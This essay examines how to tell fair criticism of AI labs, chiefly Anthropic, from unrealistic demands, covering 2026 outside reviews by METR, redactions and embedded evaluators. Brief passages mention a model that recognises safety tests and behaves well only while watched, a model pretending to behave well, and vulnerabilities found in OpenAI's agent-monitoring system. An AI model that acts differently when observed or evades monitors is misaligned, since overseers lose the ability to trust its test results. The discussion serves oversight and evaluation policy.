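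Critics can make the difference clearer by asking for one thing at a time. When Anthropic exempted more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who had collaborated with the company on research, wrote that he appreciated the new protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that the company could meet it. Anthropic could have satisfied him on that point with an earlier and more prominent announcement, without making its computers more secure.

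### Where the post does reach for an ideal

Samin's critics had a better case against his conclusion than against his individual complaints. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI employee who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, called "Anthropic is untrustworthy" an "extremely low-resolution claim". He wanted Samin to say whether Anthropic was untrustworthy compared with other labs, with companies in general, or with some standard that readers could accept or reject. He thought it misleading to divide organisations into trustworthy and untrustworthy when they differ by degree.

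A label like "untrustworthy" has no obvious threshold. Every large company has broken some promise or made some misleading statement, so if one such failure is enough, none can pass and the perfectionism charge is correct. A critic who means a pattern of failures should say how many, how serious, and over what period. Ngo also remarked that outsiders underestimate how many things the leaders of a lab are handling at once, so that even broadly trustworthy people will fail to do a few of them.

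Samin does compare Anthropic with an ideal at one point, writing that it behaved much worse over SB 1047 than "some idealized version of Anthropic" that cared about safety and reasonable legislation. He also says that the other AI companies behaved much worse than Anthropic. These statements are compatible, but they support different conclusions. An engineer choosing between two labs needs the comparison with real competitors. Someone deciding whether to help build these models at all might reasonably also care how far Anthropic falls short of the ideal, because they could choose to work at neither lab.

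Samin himself presented a sentence as a quotation from an Anthropic employee when it was another person's recollection of a conversation. After a reader pointed this out, he first labelled it as approximate, then deleted it and apologised. His response suggests a more realistic standard than perfection: correcting errors promptly and describing them accurately. Anthropic partly meets this standard on its severance terms, because it changed them quickly once Habryka had written about them, but it didn't volunteer the information when OpenAI's terms came to light.

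One commenter partly accepted the charge of being unrealistic. He agreed that a company in the current race would put itself at a disadvantage by keeping every promise. But he pointed out that auditors, and firms in many safety-critical industries, depend on their reputation for honesty and can go bankrupt if they lose it. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. So "unrealistic" may only mean that customers don't yet punish AI companies for breaking their word, and customers, investors and governments could change that.

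### A demand that does set a very high bar

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could greatly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, were among the signatories.

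This standard is far more demanding than any in the table. Researchers disagree sharply about how dangerous advanced AI is, and a determined minority could prevent a consensus for decades. The signatories didn't say who would decide that a consensus existed, or what share of scientists it required. It may also be hard to show that a system is controllable before anyone has built it. A defender of the labs can fairly argue that the conditions might never be met, and that people who want a permanent ban should say so.

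Even so, the signatories didn't ask for certainty. A broad consensus leaves room for dissent, and scientists who agree that something is safe don't usually mean that nothing could go wrong. Aviation regulators already require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they generally interpret as a chance of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Manufacturers meet this standard by analysing designs and testing components before the aircraft carries passengers. Learning to do this took decades of experience with aircraft, and AI developers have nothing comparable, but the example shows that a standard can be extremely strict without requiring perfection.

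Developers can also comply with the prohibition without proving anything, by not building superintelligence. Whether governments could enforce a worldwide ban is a separate problem. Demsetz's advice applies to both sides, who should compare a ban that some developers evade with whatever regulation they would otherwise expect, which will also have gaps. Supporters shouldn't compare the existing race with a ban that everybody obeys, and opponents shouldn't reject a ban merely because somebody would break it.

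### Why one person's precaution is another's perfectionism

After the OpenAI employee described many critiques as unrealistic, another commenter suggested that the real disagreement was about the probability of catastrophe. Compromises that look pragmatic to someone who thinks the probability is low are unacceptable to someone who thinks it is high. When a third commenter thought catastrophe was likely, Anthropic's safety record hardly mattered to him, because the company was helping to push capabilities forward when everyone should have been stopping. Now that he thinks catastrophe is unlikely, he believes Anthropic has done a lot of good.

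People can even disagree in this way when they accept exactly the same level of risk. Suppose four people all agree that a lab may release a model if the chance of it causing a catastrophe is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The lab has a safety test that a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes only 1 time in 20. By Bayes' rule, each pass divides the odds of danger by 20:

odds after *n* passes = starting odds ÷ 20ⁿ

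If someone starts with a probability of 1 in 10, the odds are 1 to 9. The odds fall to 1 to 180 after one pass, 1 to 3,600 after two, and 1 to 72,000 after three. The rounded results for all four people are as follows.

| Starting estimate of danger | After one pass | After two passes | After three passes | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 72,000 | 3 |
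| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 8 million | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 80 million | 0 |

If the lab's managers start with a 1 in 1,000 estimate of the chance of catastrophe, they will think one test is enough, and a critic who insists on three will seem impossible to please. If the critic starts at 1 in 10, the managers will seem to be releasing a model that still has a 1 in 180 chance of catastrophe. They have the same attitude to risk but different starting estimates, so each will think the other's attitude is strange.

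The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. A model that could recognise one test and behave well until it was over might recognise all three, in which case the second and third passes would add almost no evidence. The pessimistic critic would stay at about 1 in 180 and would reject the model however often the lab repeated that kind of test. The critic would accept a different kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to inspect what the model was trying to do, although rejecting the model after so many passes could look like perfectionism.

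The managers can find out whether the critic is asking for perfection by asking what remaining risk would be acceptable. The charge is right if the critic says none, but if the critic says 1 in 10,000, they can argue about the starting estimate and the quality of the tests. Anthropic is not well placed to dismiss a high starting estimate as naive, because in September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go very badly with AI at 25 per cent, though he was talking about AI in general, not about a single model.

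Disagreement about the risk from AI is a plausible source of the perfectionism charge when a critic wants a lab to slow down or stop, but it explains complaints about secrecy and broken promises poorly. Someone who puts the risk close to zero could still object to a contract that forbids people to mention that they have signed it. Another reader of Samin's post was confused that so many commenters were discussing whether Anthropic had done more good than harm, when the post was about whether to take its leaders' statements at face value.

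### Do people judge well-meaning companies more harshly?

Defenders sometimes complain that Anthropic attracts more criticism than less careful companies because it tries harder. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) reports something similar in four psychology experiments about charity, which tested how people judge someone who does good partly for selfish reasons.

In one study, participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and another that she worked at a coffee shop. The shelter group rated the man as less moral than the coffee shop group did, although his motive was the same and only the shelter helped anyone in need. A third group read both versions and rated him as equally moral in each, so people did not penalise him for doing some good when they could compare the two.

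Newman and Cain proposed that charity makes people imagine a purer alternative. Readers of the shelter story thought about how the man might have volunteered without wanting anything in return, while readers of the coffee shop story didn't think about altruism at all. Another experiment used a campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease in Africa. Participants thought better of the company when the researchers reminded them that it hadn't needed to give anything.

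If people react to AI labs in the same way, a lab that spends heavily on safety while making money could get a worse reputation than one that spends nothing. One writer who had often criticised Anthropic later said that being so hard on it in particular had been a mistake. He advised engineers determined to work on capabilities to do so there, partly because of its safety culture. Like Newman and Cain's third group, he had started to compare the company with its actual competitors.

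But the experiments measured first impressions of strangers and of a shop's charity campaign. Gap didn't cause the diseases it was helping to fight, whereas a lab's safeguards limit a danger the lab itself creates. The ratings also can't show that a specific complaint is false, since a critic might dislike Anthropic unfairly and still be right about its severance agreements.

Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand (2017) studied a different reason for harsh judgment in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* They suspected that people dislike hypocrites mainly for sending a false signal, because condemning a behaviour implies that you don't engage in it. In the first of five studies, 619 participants read stories about wrongdoing such as cheating in an exam. They thought better of a character who condemned it, but only when they weren't told how the character behaved. In the second,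 condemning an act improved a person's reputation more than claiming not to do it.

In the third study, participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied directly about their own conduct. The fourth tested what Jordan and colleagues called honest hypocrites, who condemned an act but admitted sometimes doing it themselves. Participants didn't judge them negatively for the inconsistency. In the fifth study, hypocrites confessed to an unrelated wrong instead, and participants still judged them negatively.

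These results suggest that a lab can fall short of its ideals without looking hypocritical if it admits the specific shortfall. Anthropic does this when it recommends a level of security for the whole industry and says that its own is lower. A general statement that no company is perfect is more like the unrelated confession, because it doesn't correct any false impression people have formed about a particular promise. The participants judged individuals in short stories, so it is only a guess that the public would treat a company the same way.

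### When a higher standard is fair

It is fair to expect more of a lab that has gained something by claiming to be more careful. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic exists to make AI go well and that "standard corporate best practices won't cut it when the stakes are this high", and he asked people to keep up the pressure. A company that recruits on this basis has told its staff what to expect, and some of them may have turned down other jobs because they believed it. They can reasonably hold Anthropic to that claim even if its rivals never made one, but not to whatever they imagine an ideal company would do.

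A higher standard is also fair when the lab uses its carefulness to justify building the technology, as Anthropic does. A competitor that never offered this justification has the same basic duty not to endanger people, but Anthropic has taken on additional duties.

The standard becomes unfair when a lab would have escaped criticism by doing less. Much of the evidence against Anthropic comes from policies, version histories and test results that it chose to publish, and Samin would have had far fewer broken commitments to list if it had published nothing. Critics who count only broken promises reward companies for making none. They can avoid this by also counting a missing policy as a failure, so that a lab that publishes a demanding safety plan and follows most of it scores better than a lab that never wrote one.

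## Telling a fair complaint from a deflection: the checks in order

Suppose critics ask a lab to let a particular outside team test its next model for two weeks before its June release, and the lab objects. To judge whether the objection is fair, a reader can ask seven questions in order. The table shows what a fair complaint and a deflection might look like for each question.

| Question | Fair complaint | Deflection |
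|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the reply answer the demand as stated? | "We can't give this team two weeks before June." | "We can't open our models to everyone who asks." |
| 2. Which claim does it make? | "We could do it, but we'd lose a large contract." | "It's unworkable," when the real objection is to the delay. |
| 3. What obstacle does it name? | The test server also holds customers' data, and separating the two will take until August. | "There are security concerns." |
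| 4. Has anyone done it? | A rival has, but its testers saw much less. | "Our situation is unique." |
| 5. When did the lab first mention the obstacle? | In its testing plan a year ago. | A week after the team asked for a start date. |
| 6. What is the nearest feasible alternative, and is the lab doing it? | The team starts now on an older model that runs elsewhere. | Nothing happens until the full test is possible. |
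| 7. Is the lab working to remove the obstacle? | Two engineers are building a separate server. | "We're exploring options." |

Doing the checks in this order saves work, because if the lab has answered a different demand, nobody needs to investigate its servers until it has answered the right one. The type of claim then determines which obstacle to look for and which precedent matters. For example, if a lab says complying alone would be futile, the useful precedent is a company that acted alone. If it thinks outside testing is a bad idea, there may be no obstacle, and the critic should argue about the merits of testing.

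### How the questions can mislead

People sometimes answer a larger demand than the one they received because they expect it to come next. Hatfield-Dodds raised one such problem in 2024: a lab that admits one team may have to explain to thirty others why it turned them away. This worry about precedent is fair, provided the lab also answers the request it received.

People also use "can't" loosely. Someone who says they can't come to dinner may only want to finish some work. One careless "can't" from a busy employee is therefore weak evidence of deflection, and a critic should ask what the employee meant. The evidence is stronger if the lab keeps saying "impossible" after conceding that it could do the thing by giving something else up.

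A rival lab may have succeeded with a weaker version of the measure. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code and found several vulnerabilities. But OpenAI had people accompany them on site, and the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently tell readers what OpenAI had redacted. A critic who wants a lab to show outsiders its code can cite this review as a good precedent, but it gives little support to a demand that evaluators be free to publish.

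An honest lab may discover an obstacle late, especially if it has never tried the measure before. Its explanation is believable if it had been doing the work, can show when it found the problem, and reported it soon afterward. The explanation is less believable if anyone would have foreseen the problem. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky objects to a strong presumption against any change to a safety policy and wants each change judged on its merits. He is right that timing alone can't show that a change is wrong, but it can be a reason to look harder at the explanation. Declaring obstacles early isn't always a good sign, because a lab could list every conceivable difficulty in advance and then claim to have warned everybody.

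The nearest alternative may be worse than nothing if people mistake it for what the critic asked for. A two-hour test would find little, but the lab could still advertise that outsiders had tested its model. An alternative is worth having if it reduces the danger that worried the critic and if the lab is honest about the alternative's limits.

Any lab can say it is trying to remove the obstacle, so staff, spending and dates are better evidence. A lab may also be right to leave an obstacle in place because the burden of removing it outweighs the value of the measure, but it should then present its objection as one about the burden.

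One bad answer doesn't prove that a lab is deflecting, and counting the bad answers wouldn't work because some matter more than others. What the lab is doing in the meantime should usually count most. If it is running the best test it can, it has given the public most of what was available, even if it noticed the problem embarrassingly late. Perfect documentation of an obstacle doesn't help the public if the lab has put no substitute in place.

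### Checks on the critics

Critics have obligations too. They should name a step the lab could take now, say what would satisfy them, and not change that standard once the lab has met it.

RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators against retaliation by AI companies. A lab could act on the request for protection straight away by promising in a contract not to cut off evaluators who publish unwelcome results. The request for "broad access" is vaguer, and a lab would need to know which systems it covers.

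A critic outside the company may not know enough to name a specific step the lab should take. Someone can spot a dangerous gap in a lab's security without knowing how to close it, and it would be unfair to dismiss them for that. They can describe the result they want and let the lab choose the method.

After Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to an employee's in October 2026, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs commented that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". According to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he also called the access a real step that he would rather have than not. His test was whether Anthropic would add evaluators as its models became more capable. This is fair criticism because he gave credit for the step and said what he would look for next. It would be easier to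 tell whether Anthropic had passed his test if he had said how many evaluators it should add.

Some demands are impossible to meet together. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that sceptics object to METR as an evaluator of Anthropic because of financial and personal ties between them. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but companies let it use their models for free, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The worry is reasonable, but many of the people qualified to inspect a frontier lab have worked at one or alongside one. If a critic rejects all of them as compromised and everyone else as unqualified, no evaluator can pass, and the perfectionism charge is correct. The critic could instead ask for specific protections, such as barring people from reviewing a former employer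 or having a government agency choose the evaluator. Amodei has since proposed something close to the second, a law under which government agencies, or organisations they license, would test commercial models, according to WPXI.

A critic can fairly ask for more after a lab complies. The first request may have been the start of a list that the lab had already seen, or the models may have become more dangerous since. It is unfair to tell a lab that a step would be enough and then treat it as worthless once the lab has taken it. Stein-Perlman avoided this by marking the bug bounty "Done!" while leaving his other requests open. If critics never acknowledge that a lab has met a demand, its managers will have less reason to meet the next one.

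### When only the lab has the evidence

When there are no regulator's findings, it makes sense to put the burden of proof for each point on whoever is able to find out the answer. A critic can show that a step would reduce a danger and is plausibly feasible, but only the lab knows how it has arranged its servers and what it has already tried.

If the lab won't let a reviewer check those facts even in confidence, the refusal is some evidence that the lab is exaggerating. Suppose an outsider thinks a claimed obstacle is equally likely to be real or exaggerated, and that a lab would let a reviewer check a real obstacle nine times in ten but an exaggerated one only one time in ten. If the lab refuses, the probability that the obstacle is real falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. But if half of the labs with real obstacles would refuse because they had good reasons for secrecy, it falls only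 to about 36 per cent. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of exaggeration when the information is dangerous to share, and stronger evidence when the lab has turned down a reviewer who could have kept it safe.

People still have to decide what to do before anyone has checked the lab's complaint. Wrongly accepting it leaves the public without a safeguard, while wrongly rejecting it may waste the lab's money or expose the lab to undeserved criticism. When the safeguard is meant to prevent a catastrophe, the first mistake is usually worse, so an unverified complaint is a poor reason to drop a precaution. There are exceptions, because some safeguards create dangers of their own. Showing a lab's most sensitive systems to more people, for example, gives thieves more people to bribe.

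A confidential review still depends on trust, because the public has to trust the reviewer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an extensive review of this kind, which studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's estimates of their progress, and interviews with researchers. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, also mentions measurements of how Anthropic trained its models, the computing power it spent on each area of training, and forecasts for future models.

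METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what the evidence means as well as its honesty in reporting it.

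Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he gave two reasons for them: the details were commercially sensitive, and publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a good one, because faster rivals would add to the danger METR was investigating. But both are reasons to hide the same facts, so outsiders can't tell which redactions Anthropic would have made without a commercial lead to protect.

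Even with heavy redactions, a reviewer can catch things that the public can't. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but readers couldn't tell from it how close to two Anthropic's estimate was.

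The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the later assessment. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her as saying that it looked as though Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. When a company both sets a threshold and holds the measurements, it should have to show a reviewer that it is still below the threshold.

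### Outside review of Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, but required outside review only in certain circumstances. It wrote that its current models did not yet require outside review, and that it was running pilots and working towards that goal. Karnofsky welcomed this move. If a critic had demanded outside review of every report from the start, Anthropic could have objected that such reviews were new, that a great deal could go wrong if one was mistaken, and that few impartial people were qualified to do them.

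These objections would answer the demand as stated, but they differ in kind. The shortage of reviewers and the lack of experience both concern ability. Companies and reviewers gain experience by doing reviews, though, so inexperience is a better reason to start small than to wait. The high stakes are a reason to be careful about who does the reviewing and how much weight to put on a single result. They are also a reason to have a review, since a company's mistakes about catastrophic risk are the ones outsiders most need to catch.

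The shortage was real and lasted into autumn. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic set out in October for evaluators of frontier models: the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model was only pretending to behave well; independence from the company; sufficient access; and freedom to publish. METR was the only organisation with the highest level of access. But Anthropic itself grants or withholds access and freedom to publish, so only expertise and independence can really be scarce.

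Outside review had also already happened. METR's *Featured Research* lists a review, dated 28 October 2025, of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. That was four months before the new policy. In February Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the same risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published its review on 12 March. METR also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models that spring for a joint report.

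METR then reviewed part of the first risk report under the new policy. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. On 8 May METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crudely worded to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a no. The review came less than eleven weeks after the policy was announced, and it caught the kind of mistake that reviewers are meant to catch.

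But METR had examined only the section on automated research. Its success doesn't prove that Anthropic could have found qualified reviewers for every section in February. Reviewing the section on biological weapons, for instance, takes different expertise, and Anthropic later turned to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for that.

Anthropic does well on the questions about alternatives and effort. It announced the limits on outside review along with the policy, was already running pilots, and says it has been building its system of outside evaluators since 2025. It would be unfair to say it used the shortage of reviewers as an excuse to do nothing.

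In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports this and Anthropic's reply that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The company said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish.

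Anthropic can't plausibly have discovered the problem of trade secrets that month. Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without a lab's consent, so labs were already dealing with the problem. On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms without a veto. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic could require narrow redactions, which METR could publicly dispute without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic did need to protect secrets, but it chose to demand strict editorial control to do so. If the sources were right about 5 October, it gave up in ten days a control that it had treated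 as necessary.

Some of that control remains. SecureBio has a lower level of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves this right with new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and the two sides build a working relationship. This is a good reason to read a draft and point out errors, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should be able to block the final version. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review.

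McCandlish wrote that the work behind the November report began well before Amodei's September commitment and was separate from it. This makes the report more useful for judging February, because it shows that Anthropic could arrange deep access before it had promised embedded evaluators.

So in February Anthropic had a good reason not to promise a full review of every report, but no comparable reason to leave review optional for the subjects METR was already examining. It could have committed either to commission a review of those sections or to explain in the report why it could not get one. That would have protected the company if METR was busy or declined, and let readers see when a review was missing because of the shortage of reviewers.

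Employee-level access is a harder case. Evaluators needed computers, desks, permissions and a contract, none of which required new technology. But negotiating the contract and deciding what to keep off limits takes months, and METR needed people to send. Anthropic probably couldn't have had evaluators in place in February. If it had committed then, it could probably have had them there by the summer, so the wait until September looks mostly like a choice.

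The main remaining dispute is over the redactions, and critics can ask for less than full publication. Anthropic could show the same redacted evidence to a second evaluator and let it publish whether it agrees with METR. The public would then learn whether the conclusions depend on who reads the evidence, without rivals seeing any of the details.
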